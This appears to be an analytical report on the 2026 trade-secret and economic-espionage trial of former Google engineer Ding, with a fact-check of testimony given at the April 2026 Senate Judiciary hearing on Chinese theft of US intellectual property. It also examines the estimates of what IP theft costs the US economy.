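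The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 court days. Ding had pleaded not guilty to every count. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that the case was "about power" and that two powerful entities, Google and the government, had joined forces against one man. That argument almost brought the FBI interview back into the case. *Google Ex-Staffer Attys In 'Grave Danger' Of Testimony Misstep* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that on the third day Chhabria warned the defence that portraying Google and the government as partners created a "grave danger" that he would admit the interview.

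The interview could have hurt Ding on the question of intent. When an agent asked whether Google might regard a Chinese start-up as a competitor, he said he "didn't think like that" and asked for time to consider it.

### Were the documents trade secrets?

The jury had to consider 105 documents in seven categories and mark on the verdict form which ones were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. Krsulich asked jurors to hold prosecutors to their burden of proof for every document.

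To show that the secrets were valuable, prosecutors argued that Ding could avoid much of the design work behind a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build. To show that Google had protected them, prosecutors called a Google security manager to describe Ding's copy-and-paste method, according to *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026). This testimony also helped them argue intent, because it suggested that Google had a system for catching leaks and that Ding had found a way around it.

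The defence denied that the documents were secret, properly protected or valuable. Its most serious challenge was over how well Google had protected them. Prosecutors had alleged that Google gave access to the secrets only to employees whose jobs involved them, but the defence said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and others had one they did not need, such as an image of a cartoon marked "Confidential". Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing that "no one seemed to know what the system was", Bloomberg Government reported.

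These facts weaken the claim that Google tightly controlled the information, but they do not show that Google left it unprotected. A company can reasonably share a design with a large workforce if everyone has promised to keep it confidential and outsiders cannot see it. Still, such wide access makes it harder to argue that Google considered each document especially sensitive.

The defence also pointed to Google's patents. Patents are public, so anything they disclose can no longer be a trade secret. Their effect on the case depends on how much of a document they disclose. A patent might explain the principle by which chips exchange data, for example, while an internal specification gives the settings engineers chose and the performance they measured. Prosecutors could concede that the principle is public and still claim the details as secret.

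Krsulich compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had invested in infrastructure. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* that the defence finished its case on 27 January with testimony from its technical expert, who said the documents would be of little use to a competitor.

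Both sides could be right, because the documents could be valuable for saving a competitor some design work even if no one could rebuild Google's system from them. The defence therefore had to persuade jurors of the stronger claim that the documents were worth almost nothing to a rival.

### Did Ding mean to use them?

For the theft counts, prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended to do with the secrets, but not that he had used them. They relied mainly on his pitches to investors and on how his copying kept pace with his fundraising. Ding stood to gain financially. According to the first indictment, investors in Rongshu heard that he owned 20% of its stock. MiraclePlus took a 7% stake in Zhisuan, for which its standard investment was $300,000. A pitch deck from the spring of 2023 credited Ding with leading the design and development of "Google Accelerator". The day after his presentation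 in Beijing, MiraclePlus published a biography saying that Google Research, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were using a platform he had built at Google.

Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome told the jury that Ding had wanted more from his career than his own knowledge or skill could provide, "so he stole". With this argument, the prosecution could use Ding's exaggerations as evidence of motive, because someone who had promised investors a platform he couldn't build from memory would have a strong reason to copy Google's documents.

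Fondo answered that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. He said that prosecutors were accusing Ding of intending for months "to do stuff that he never actually did" and were asking the jury to speculate. Krsulich said there was no evidence that Ding had used the technology to harm Google. The defence said that engineers in Silicon Valley often plan a start-up before they leave a large employer. Krsulich said that breaking Google's rules might make Ding a bad employee, but that this was not a crime.

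Prosecutors had no record of Ding opening the notes after uploading them, although he spent much of 2023 developing a company that supposedly depended on them. The lack of use was relevant evidence, though not a complete defence. Jurors could infer that he had kept the notes out of habit, or that he was saving them until he had left Google and raised enough money to start building.

Ding's attempts at concealment made the innocent explanation harder to accept, because an engineer who keeps notes to help his memory has no obvious reason to sign a false statement that he has deleted them. But Ding was also hiding a second job, and the borrowed badge and his denial that he was looking for work could have been meant only to conceal that.

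### Did he intend to benefit the Chinese state?

Prosecutors tried to avoid giving the impression that Ding was on trial for being Chinese or for starting a company in China. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," Boome told the jury. He said the crime was taking Google's technology, building a business on it and offering to help a foreign government build the same thing.

*Stolen Google AI Info Valuable To Rivals And China, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that prosecutors called a foreign policy expert to show that AI is a major priority for the Chinese government. The jury also heard evidence about the purpose of talent programmes. This testimony gave jurors the background to Ding's slides and application. It could show what the Chinese government wanted, but proof that Ding meant to provide it had to come from his own words and actions.

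Prosecutors had more direct evidence in Ding's plans to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said that he intended to help develop an AI supercomputer and collaborate on custom machine-learning chips, but it did not name the entities when it announced the verdict. Zhisuan's presentations listed several state-linked organisations as prospects, but the lists do not show which two prosecutors meant. If jurors accepted the evidence of these plans, they did not need to decide whether helping the Chinese AI industry also helps the government, because a state-controlled body can itself be a foreign instrumentality.

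Some of the messages were ambiguous. Wang Fei, who worked for Zhisuan part-time, compared the team's situation to the hardships of Qian Xuesen, the US-educated engineer who returned to China in the 1950s and helped develop its first satellite and intercontinental missile. Ding laughed and told her to "stop this topic right here". He may have been uncomfortable with the comparison or worried about leaving a record of it. Because Wang made the comparison, it is weak evidence of how Ding saw the company.

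Krsulich told jurors they would hear no evidence that Ding had passed the technology to the Communist Party or that it was military. A conviction did not require either. The more important defence argument was that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to use the documents to benefit the government. He could have wanted state customers, as he wanted private ones, to make money. He could still be guilty of economic espionage if he knew the theft would benefit a state body, but prosecutors had to prove that knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt.

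### The verdict

The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January 2026 and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts the next day, after about three hours of deliberation. Fondo said he respected the verdict but disagreed with it. Chhabria ruled that Ding was not a flight risk and let him remain free until sentencing, Bloomberg Government reported.

The Justice Department now described the case differently than it had in March 2024. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said Ding had stolen the secrets "while pursuing PRC government-aligned ventures". Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said Ding had stolen them "on behalf of China's government" and that the conviction was the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

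Rozhavsky's phrase went further than the verdict. Stealing on behalf of a government suggests acting as its representative or at its request. Chhabria had already ruled that prosecutors did not need to prove any such relationship, and they presented no evidence that a Chinese official had directed Ding. News reports also contained errors. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* said Ding was accused of sharing the stolen material with two Chinese companies, although the trial had produced no evidence that he did.

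In convicting Ding of theft, the jurors rejected his main defences. They agreed that he had stolen trade secrets in each of the seven categories and intended someone other than Google to profit. The verdict form also required them to decide which documents qualified as trade secrets. Three hours of deliberation would have given them less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents, even without discussing intent. But they had already heard 11 days of evidence and may have agreed from the start, so the short time does not prove they were careless.

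Miller (2026), in *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*, reported that some jurors later told the legal news service MLex that the verdict rested on the kind of information Ding took and how he acquired it. Those reasons explain the theft convictions well but the economic espionage convictions much less, since neither the content of a chip design nor the method of copying it shows which government, if any, the thief expected to benefit.

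The superseding indictment allowed jurors to convict Ding on each espionage count if he stole, copied or possessed the secrets, either intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The guilty verdict does not show which of these alternatives the jurors accepted. They could have relied on the planned work with state-controlled entities, the talent application or both.

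It is also unclear from the verdict when the jurors thought Ding had formed the intention to benefit the Chinese state. They may have believed that he planned to work with state bodies from his first upload in 2022, or they may have treated his approaches to those bodies in late 2023 as enough, without asking what he had intended when he copied the files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing in June 2026 that they had never linked the later plans to the earlier theft.

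## The Senate hearing of 22 April 2026

Twelve weeks after the jury convicted Ding, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". According to the committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026), the full committee heard three witnesses: Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law at the Asia Society; Tom Lyons; and Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their subject, intellectual property (IP), was broader than Ding's crime because it includes patents, copyrights and trademarks as well as trade secrets.

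Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, chaired the hearing in place of the committee's chairman, Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP*. Grassley submitted a written statement.

### What the senators wanted

Tillis opened with an estimate that Chinese IP theft costs the United States $400 billion to $600 billion a year, but he also said that Americans had to stop believing that China cannot innovate. He has long promoted changes to patent law. Legis1, a political news and data service, reported that he used the hearing to build a case for his Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would let inventors patent more kinds of inventions.

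Ted Cruz of Texas was more concerned with weapons. He showed pictures of the American F-35 fighter beside China's J-35 and recalled that Su Bin, a Chinese national, had pleaded guilty to stealing F-35 data. He also described a Supreme Court case he had argued over a deep fryer. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade group for domestic producers, a Chinese company had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, taken it apart and sold a copy in the United States. That differs from what Ding did, because reverse engineering is not trade-secret theft, and although selling the copy can infringe a patent, patent infringement is not a crime in the United States.

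Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, objected to the country's openness to foreign researchers. She said the government seemed "oblivious" to the fact that it was inviting in many of the people who stole from it. Grassley made a similar argument in his statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property*, 2026). He cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to help with state intelligence work if asked, and wrote that any Chinese visitor could therefore become a spy.

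Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the Trump administration would let China buy advanced Nvidia chips in return for 25% of the deal, according to his office's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing On China’s Theft* (2026). Toner answered that control over chips and computing power was the country's best lever in AI competition with China, and that she was encouraged by how few chips had been sold. Cohen called the sales "highly problematic" but said that refusing to sell might be more so, and that the government needed to understand the question much better. Ding's files on GPU systems are more useful to a Chinese company that can buy the chips.

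Durbin also asked Lyons whether universities could still admit foreign students to sensitive research. Lyons favoured much closer vetting but said an outright ban should not be considered. His answer was milder than the positions of Moody and Grassley, and closer to Durbin's warning against a response that targets people of Chinese descent.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, turned from China to the American companies developing advanced AI, which include Google, the victim in Ding's case. These companies often argue that they need freedom from IP rules to beat China. Hawley suggested that their goals might be "every bit as nefarious" as those of foreign competitors, and asked what good winning would do if they displaced millions of workers and destroyed the IP system in the process. Toner told him that the companies were serious about building machines that outperform people at everything,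 and that the government was not taking this seriously enough.

### Lyons and the 2430 Group

Lyons is a former senior operations officer at the CIA. According to his biography at The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he has worked mainly on counterterrorism and China in a career of more than 20 years, part of it in the private sector. In 2021 he left the CIA and helped set up the 2430 Group, a non-profit that studies how foreign states spy on Western companies. It also works with American companies and universities to protect their research.

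The group's director, Glenn Chafetz, has a similar background. According to The Cipher Brief's *Glenn Chafetz*, he spent most of his career at the CIA and served three times as chief of station, the officer in charge of the agency's work in a foreign country. The group publishes a newsletter, *The Red Report*, on politics in China and the risks for foreign companies there.

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, described a CIA career focused on the capabilities and intentions of foreign adversaries, "not intellectual property theft", but he said that anyone in intelligence work saw the evidence of Chinese economic espionage. He did not claim that he or his group had taken part in the Ding investigation. His testimony on the case is therefore an informed outsider's reading of public information, and its value depends on how closely it follows the trial.

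### What Lyons wrote and what Fox News reported

Lyons's 16-page statement discusses Ding in nine sentences. Lyons cited the case, along with thefts from American Superconductor, Nortel and Apple, to argue that the United States prosecutes individual thieves but does not act against the system behind them.

He reported that Ding was found guilty on all fourteen counts and had stolen more than two thousand pages, including the designs of Google's sixth-generation TPU. He was most struck that Ding had advertised the stolen designs to investors in China as what set his company apart. "The theft was a credential," he wrote, and he took this as a sign that stolen IP had become a qualification for venture funding. He concluded that "the technology is gone" and predicted that low-cost, state-subsidised Chinese products would follow in several years.

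Macias (2026) put it differently in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, the Fox News report that spread the testimony. According to the report, Lyons told senators about an engineer who stole AI secrets for China and "went on to use the technology to build a company".

Both halves of that sentence go further than the written passage. There, Lyons mentioned the economic espionage counts but did not write that Ding had stolen "for China". He wrote that Ding had used the technology as a selling point, which is a smaller claim than saying he had built a company with it, and easier to defend.

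Macias quoted Lyons several times on the general threat but never on Ding, and took the details of the case from prosecutors. She also wrote that Lyons had worked on Chinese economic espionage for more than 20 years, though he described his speciality more broadly in his own account of his career. Her headline called the testimony "explosive", although the facts about Ding had been public since at least January.

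Lyons may have said more about Ding aloud. The committee's page for the hearing has the written statements but no transcript. NTD's *Senate Hearing Examines China’s Ongoing Theft of US Innovation* (2026) showed the hearing live. IPWatchdog, Legis1, the Coalition for a Prosperous America and Durbin's office all quote or paraphrase Lyons, but not on Ding. His opening remarks seem to have followed the written text closely, but not word for word. For example, the written text compares a US start-up with the PLA, the Chinese military, while Legis1 reports him saying "the resources of the PLA". He may also have strengthened the passage on Ding as he spoke, so only the written version can safely be attributed to him.

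When Cruz asked about the J-35, Lyons said that China had also obtained the technology behind a transport aircraft and American drones, and added, "It's all gone." He was talking about military aircraft and Su Bin, not Google's chips.

### The claims against the record of that day

In a few sentences, Lyons described the verdict, drew his own conclusions and then made a forecast. The table separates the three and shows the state of the case on the day he testified, four months before the judge overturned the espionage convictions.

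| Lyons's statement | What it rested on | Position on 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A jury found Ding guilty on fourteen counts | The verdict | Correct: seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| He stole over two thousand pages of trade secrets | Trial evidence | Correct in substance: prosecutors counted 2,425 pages in documents that they said contained trade secrets |
| The pages included designs of the sixth-generation TPU | Probably the first indictment | An allegation from 2024 that the later charges did not repeat |
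| Ding advertised the stolen designs to investors | Trial evidence and inference | Partly supported: he advertised an ability to copy Google's platform |
| Stolen IP is a qualification for venture funding | Inference | Not established by this case |
| The technology is gone | Inference | No trial evidence that anyone else received the files |
| Cheap, subsidised Chinese products will follow | Forecast | Too early to test |

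The sixth-generation TPU is the only factual detail in the passage that goes beyond the verdict. It matches the first indictment, but prosecutors dropped the version numbers when they rewrote the charges in 2025. The Justice Department's national announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, refers only to Google's custom TPU chips and systems. Documents about version 6 may well have been among the 105 at trial, because both indictments concerned the same uploads. Lyons was probably right that Ding took such material, but he presented it as part of the verdict, which does not publicly identify the TPU version.

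His statement about investors is closer to the evidence, though still inexact. The Justice Department said Ding had told potential investors several times that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Lyons was right to find such an open offer striking. But the known slides advertised Ding's experience and did not offer investors a set of Google's internal documents. The closest Ding came to displaying stolen designs was in the demonstration video he made for MiraclePlus.

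Lyons argues from Ding's pitch to the existence of a system in which theft qualifies a founder for funding, but investors could have valued Ding because he worked at Google, without knowing or caring that he had copied its files. He gave MiraclePlus a Google reference, which suggests he thought investors wanted a Google reputation. MiraclePlus invested, though the three well-known firms he met in April 2023 did not, and a promise to replicate Google's platform should have prompted questions about how he would do it lawfully. Still, one small stake from one incubator is weak evidence about Chinese venture capital in general, so Lyons's argument about a system has to rest on his other cases.

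"The technology is gone" is true in the sense that Google lost control of the documents once they were in Ding's personal account. If Lyons meant that a Chinese company or the Chinese government now has them, the trial did not support the claim, because prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone. He could still have passed on the files or the designs, since digital files are easy to duplicate and a founder can explain a design in conversation. But in that case Lyons stated as fact something that investigators with access to Ding's accounts and devices had not shown.

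The forecast also requires someone in China to possess the documents, build a working product from them, and find a way to manufacture any chips. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, written for the same hearing, Toner (2026) said that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, which the Taiwanese company TSMC overwhelmingly operates. Her point applies best to the TPU designs. Software for managing thousands of chips needs no factory, and a Chinese developer could adapt ideas from it to other hardware.

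The age of the information is another problem for the forecast. The charged copying ended in April 2023, so products that appeared "several years" after the hearing would use information at least five or six years old. Lyons had a precedent in American Superconductor, whose Chinese customer Sinovel obtained its source code and went on making turbines with it. But Sinovel was a known recipient with a factory and a product, whereas Ding's company had no known product. Even a cheap Chinese AI chip would not confirm the forecast unless someone could trace its design to Google's documents.

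Grassley's statement did not name Ding but described the Google case, along with the thefts of corn seed and missile-sensor technology. He went further than Lyons by saying that "these folks" were acting at the behest of the Chinese Communist Party as well as for its benefit. Prosecutors never presented evidence that any official had asked Ding to steal. Grassley also wrote that the engineer went back to China and then founded his company, but Ding founded it while he still worked at Google, and police arrested him in California. Grassley's account of the pitch to investors was more careful than Lyons's and followed the Justice Department's announcement.

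### The motion for acquittal

Ding's lawyers had been trying to overturn the verdict for about two months when the committee met. They requested an acquittal three weeks after the trial, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Courthouse News reported that they contested all the theft and espionage charges and also asked for a new trial. Judge Chhabria had not yet ruled.

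Neither the three witnesses nor Grassley mentioned this in writing, and the published accounts of the spoken hearing do not record anyone raising it. The omission did not make Lyons's statement about the fourteen counts wrong, since a guilty verdict stands until a court sets it aside, and defendants routinely ask for that. Lyons also could not have known how the judge would react. Swift (2026), in *Former Google engineer's economic espionage conviction questioned by US judge*, reported that Chhabria first told prosecutors on 12 May that he doubted the espionage verdict would hold.

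However, when Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial in 2025, he expressed doubt that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Anyone who had followed the case could have seen that the finding about China, which interested the senators most, was the less secure part of the verdict. The testimony could have included a sentence explaining this.

### How Cohen and Toner differed from Lyons

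The Coalition for a Prosperous America described all three witnesses as hawkish on China and said that hardly anyone played devil's advocate. That account is hard to reconcile with Cohen's testimony.

Cohen has worked on Chinese intellectual property for forty years. He was the US patent office's first IP attaché in Beijing and later ran its China team. Six days before the hearing, he wrote in *Upcoming Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026), a post on his blog China IPR, that he would argue against an excessive focus on "IP theft" but expected most of the questions to be about it.

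Cohen (2026), in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, did not dispute that theft happens or can be serious. He objected that people also use the phrase for lawful competition, patent disputes and forced technology transfer, and that it leads the government to look for criminals when it should be improving American institutions. He did not discuss Ding, but his criticism applies to using Ding's case as a guide to Chinese technology in general, because a conviction for stealing documents is little evidence of how the rest of the Chinese AI industry acquired its skills.

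Cohen and Lyons disagreed about the size of the problem. Cohen had advised the private commission whose loss estimates people in Washington often repeat, and resigned because he thought its data were overstated and many of the complaints had nothing to do with IP. Lyons told senators that the commission's figure of $600 billion a year was far too low. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, he took a German estimate of about $300 billion, said that Germany's economy was one-sixth the size of America's, and arrived at about $1.5 trillion, although multiplying by six gives $1.8 trillion. A larger problem is that the German study covered data theft in general, and losses may not grow in proportion to an economy. Neither man offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement, though Cohen said that reliable numbers do not exist.

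Lyons and Cohen also drew opposite lessons from the rarity of prosecutions. Lyons wrote that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year despite thousands of incidents, and wanted the criminal law to reach further. Cohen said that federal criminal IP cases of all kinds usually number fewer than fifty a year, which he considered normal because IP is basically a private right that owners enforce in civil courts. China has about 500,000 civil IP cases a year and 9,000 to 19,000 criminal ones. Cohen thought American pressure for more criminal enforcement there had mainly strengthened the Chinese state.

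Lyons and Cohen viewed civil lawsuits differently, partly because they had different courts in mind. Lyons considered lawsuits practically useless because a Chinese company with no American assets can ignore an American judgment. Cohen was thinking of lawsuits in China, where he said foreign companies that sue often do well. His example was the drug maker Eli Lilly, which won a preliminary injunction in a trade-secret case in Shanghai in 2013. He admitted that the evidence is incomplete, and it is becoming more so. He cited a finding that only 31 of 4,213 IP cases at China's Supreme People's Court in 2024 had been published. If the courts choose which decisions to release, the published ones may make the system look fairer than it is. Cohen also called the lack of a truly independent judiciary a significant concern.

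One of Cohen's proposals was to let companies enforce non-compete agreements against skilled employees who move abroad. These agreements bar an employee from joining a rival for a time after leaving, and California, where Google has its headquarters, broadly refuses to enforce them. Cohen argued that a company can enforce one in China more easily than it can win a trade-secret case, and without exposing more of its secrets in court. Google might have used such an agreement to challenge Ding's work for Zhisuan after he left, without proving that any document was secret. It would not have stopped the copying, which Ding did while still employed and under a contract that already forbade it.

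Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, agreed with Lyons on more points. Unlike Cohen, she cited Ding as an example of how secrets about AI hardware leave a company. She also shared Lyons's concern that state employment law can discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff with access to sensitive technology. But she asked for "a scalpel" to single out individuals and warned against anti-immigrant measures, because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI.

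Toner disagreed with Lyons mainly over why China has advanced. Lyons wrote that China was not outcompeting the United States but stealing the foundations of its advantage. Toner thought it was a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests only on theft, and she described Chinese AI researchers as innovative. She likewise treated distillation as one threat among several.

She also ranked the risks differently. She thought the most important thing for an AI company to protect is the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because a thief who obtains it gets the model's abilities without paying to train it. She put chip designs, whose usefulness is limited by access to factories, in a separate group. Other valuable secrets are research insights that fit into a sentence or two, which researchers often carry in their heads when they change jobs. These are harder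 to trace than Ding's uploads, which Google could trace once it looked for them, because a remembered idea leaves no file.

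## Lyons's case for changing the law

In *Written Testimony*, Lyons (2026) used Ding's case to argue that the United States prosecutes individuals who steal technology but rarely acts against the companies that sell it or the investors who fund them. He asked Congress for ten changes to the law, most of which would apply before a theft happens or to someone other than the thief.

### Why he thinks stealing pays

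Lyons argued that China rewards economic espionage and the United States does little to discourage it. The Chinese government publishes plans for the technologies it wants. Its talent programmes offer signing bonuses of $500,000 or more, along with housing and laboratory space. Lyons said citizens who refuse to cooperate with the state can go to prison.

American companies have reasons not to report a theft. A company that reports one must help with an investigation that can take years, and Beijing may retaliate by restricting its sales in China or disrupting its supply chain. A listed company also has to worry about its share price. Executives who focus on quarterly earnings may not see a theft as urgent, because a competing product can take years to appear.

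Lyons also blamed an accounting standard, ASC 450-20. As he described it, a company must disclose a potential loss if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. But the cost of a stolen secret depends on what a competitor will earn from it years later, which the company can usually only guess. The loss therefore stays out of the accounts, and investors have no reason to press for better security.

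Twelve years earlier, Passman had told a Judiciary subcommittee much the same about companies' silence in *Statement of Pamela Passman* (2014). She ran CREATe, a non-profit that advises companies on protecting intellectual property. She said many companies do not keep good track of their trade secrets, often fail to notice thefts and hesitate to disclose the ones they find. Google did report Ding to the FBI, but it is far richer than the small manufacturers Lyons was worried about.

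Lyons concluded that "for any rational actor" espionage has a much higher expected return than innovation. An expected return is the sum of all possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. His conclusion depends on those amounts and probabilities, but he gave no figures for them.

Suppose a technology would earn a company $150 million. Developing it costs $100 million and is certain to work, which leaves a gain of $50 million. Stealing it costs $2 million in payments to an insider, with a 50% chance of getting a working product and a 5% chance of having to pay a $10 million penalty. The expected gain from stealing is $72.5 million, which is $75 million in expected earnings minus the $2 million in payments and $0.5 million in expected penalties.

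| Assumptions | Expected gain from stealing | Gain from developing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $72.5 million | $50 million |
| Penalty rises to $20 million | $72 million | $50 million |
| Chance of a working product falls to 30% | $42.5 million | $50 million |
| Penalty rises to $300 million | $58 million | $50 million |
| Penalty rises to $300 million and the chance of paying it to 10% | $43 million | $50 million |

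Doubling a small penalty has little effect when companies rarely pay it. Whether stealing is worthwhile depends much more on the chance that the stolen files will be enough to make the product, and in this example it stops being worthwhile once that chance drops below 35%. Lyons wrote that a spy is likely to succeed, but a thief who obtains the documents must still use them to make the product. Software that a factory can load straight into its machines may give him nearly everything he needs, while chip specifications are less useful to someone who cannot manufacture the chip.

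A penalty will change a company's decision only if it is both large and likely. US law already allows a court to fine an organisation three times the value of the stolen secret, but a company with no American assets can refuse to pay. This is why several of Lyons's proposals would take away access to the American market instead of imposing a larger fine.

The calculation is different for an employee, who risks prison. Imagine an engineer who has a 20% chance of making $2 million from stolen files and would consider a conviction as bad as losing $3 million. He can expect to gain $250,000 if the chance of conviction is 5%, but to lose $200,000 if it is 20%. Better detection could therefore deter him without any change in what China offers him, contrary to Lyons's claim that "you cannot deter what a system incentivizes".

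### The thefts he cited

Lyons's best-documented example is American Superconductor, now called AMSC, which makes software that controls wind turbines. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million in products and services from AMSC. Instead, it persuaded an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to download the source code in March 2011. AMSC's shares lost more than $1 billion in value, and the company cut nearly 700 jobs, more than half of its workforce. A federal court in Wisconsin put AMSC's losses from the theft at more than $550 million.

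Lyons told senators that Sinovel was "fined $59 million". The fine was $1.5 million, the legal maximum in the case, and the other $57.5 million was restitution, as the South China Morning Post reported. The two companies had agreed on the $57.5 million in a settlement that AMSC (2018) announced three days before the sentencing. Sinovel paid $32.5 million the next day, and AMSC received the remaining $25 million that December. The court also required Sinovel to pay $850,000 to other victims.

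These payments contradict Lyons's general claim that a victim "receives nothing from the prosecution", since the court made full payment a condition of Sinovel's probation. They do support his complaint about the amount, because AMSC recovered only about a tenth of the loss the court found.

Lyons also said that Sinovel kept making turbines with the stolen software. Since July 2018, however, a licence included in the settlement has allowed Sinovel to use some of AMSC's technology in one type of turbine. The case also doesn't fit the pattern he described, in which prosecutors charge the individual and spare the company. The jury convicted Sinovel itself, and the three people charged alongside it were living in China and Serbia when the judge sentenced the company.

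His next example, the Canadian telecoms company Nortel, is much weaker evidence. Lyons said that hackers linked to the Chinese military had access to Nortel's systems for nearly a decade, during which its Chinese rival Huawei became a global leader. The hacking may have contributed to Nortel's decline before it filed for bankruptcy in 2009, but the company had also been through the collapse of the telecoms boom and an accounting scandal. Lyons did not identify a Huawei product based on Nortel's files. He also didn't mention a prosecution, so the case cannot illustrate his point about whom prosecutors choose to charge.

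Lyons described three thefts from Apple's self-driving car project and, citing the book *The Great Heist*, said espionage was part of the reason Apple abandoned the project. He objected that the Justice Department had charged individuals but not "the companies that commissioned the theft". Lyons assumed that companies had commissioned the theft, but a prosecutor would have to prove it, since an engineer can take files to improve his own prospects without anyone asking him to.

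The case of Micron, a memory-chip maker, illustrates the same problem. Lyons said employees had passed Micron's manufacturing process to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. He compared Micron's estimated loss of up to $8.75 billion with the $60 million fine on UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. He did not mention that a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 after a trial without a jury. Lyons could see the acquittal as another case of a beneficiary escaping punishment, but it also means prosecutors failed to prove their case against the company.

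Lyons was angrier about a separate patent lawsuit against Micron by YMTC, another Chinese chipmaker. The court ordered Micron to give YMTC's side 73 printed pages of source code, and Micron lost its appeals against the order. Lyons said "our courts enforced the theft," but a party that receives evidence under a court order has not stolen it. The concern about secrecy is still reasonable, because people who read the code may remember it even if a court orders the pages returned.

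Lyons's claim that companies go unpunished is too broad. Sinovel and UMC are counterexamples, and Grassley's statement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited another: a $50 million fine in March 2026 on a Chinese telecoms company that conspired to steal technology from Motorola. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* reported that Lyons told the hearing that penalties are "a small tax" compared with the benefit, which is a more defensible claim.

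### Where the $600 billion figure comes from

The senators gave different estimates of the annual cost of Chinese IP theft. Tillis said $400 billion to $600 billion and Durbin said $225 billion to $600 billion, according to IANS's *US flags China's IP theft as security threat*. Grassley gave the same range as Tillis without citing a source.

The $600 billion figure comes from a private group, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. IP Commission (2017) added together three kinds of loss, two of which it calculated as a share of the $18 trillion US economy.

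| Type of loss | Method | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | 20% of $143 billion to $203 billion in fake goods, assuming that a fifth of them replaced genuine sales | $29 billion to $41 billion |
| Pirated software | 0.1% of GDP | $18 billion |
| Stolen trade secrets | 1% to 3% of GDP | $180 billion to $540 billion |
| Total | | $227 billion to $599 billion |

Trade secrets account for about four-fifths of the lower total and nine-tenths of the higher one. The commission called China the world's main infringer, but its totals cover theft by anyone. The commission also left out most patent infringement because it lacked reliable data.

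The $400 billion appears to come from William Evanina, a senior US counterintelligence official, who said in 2015 that economic espionage through hacking cost the country that much a year. The commission mentioned his figure because it fell within its own range. The range of $400 billion to $600 billion therefore seems to combine his estimate for hacking with a private group's upper estimate for a much wider set of losses.

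The estimate that trade-secret theft costs 1% to 3% of GDP comes from a 2014 study by CREATe and the accounting firm PwC. As Passman explained to senators that year, the study used the cost of other illicit activities, such as fraud, corruption and copyright theft, as a proxy rather than counting stolen secrets.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, argued that this method cannot support the result. The earlier study listed eight proxies and relied on the four that fell between 1% and 3% of GDP. These activities have little in common with trade-secret theft except that they are illegal. The earlier study also used research and development spending, which is about 1.8% of GDP worldwide, as a guide to the value of trade secrets. By that measure, the upper estimate would mean that the secrets stolen each year are worth more than the secrets companies develop.

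For their own estimate, Ciuriak and Ptashkina compared trade secrets with goods in a shop. American retailers lose about 1.62% of their stock to shoplifters, dishonest employees and other causes. In 2019 foreigners paid American owners $128.75 billion to use their intellectual property. Applying the 1.62% rate to that sum gives a loss of about $2 billion a year, or 0.01% of GDP.

This figure is probably too low. The most valuable secrets are often ones a company would never license, and those add nothing to the $128.75 billion. AMSC's loss alone would equal more than a quarter of the annual total. Still, the estimate depends heavily on the proxy, since two proxies that sound defensible give results that differ by a factor of 90 or more.

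The US International Trade Commission estimated the loss to China more directly in 2010, according to Cohen's post *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (China IPR, 2019). The commission's estimate was $48.2 billion, mostly in lost sales, but the range was $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion because many companies could not calculate what they had lost. Most experts who spoke to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, thought it difficult or impossible to quantify the effect on the whole economy.

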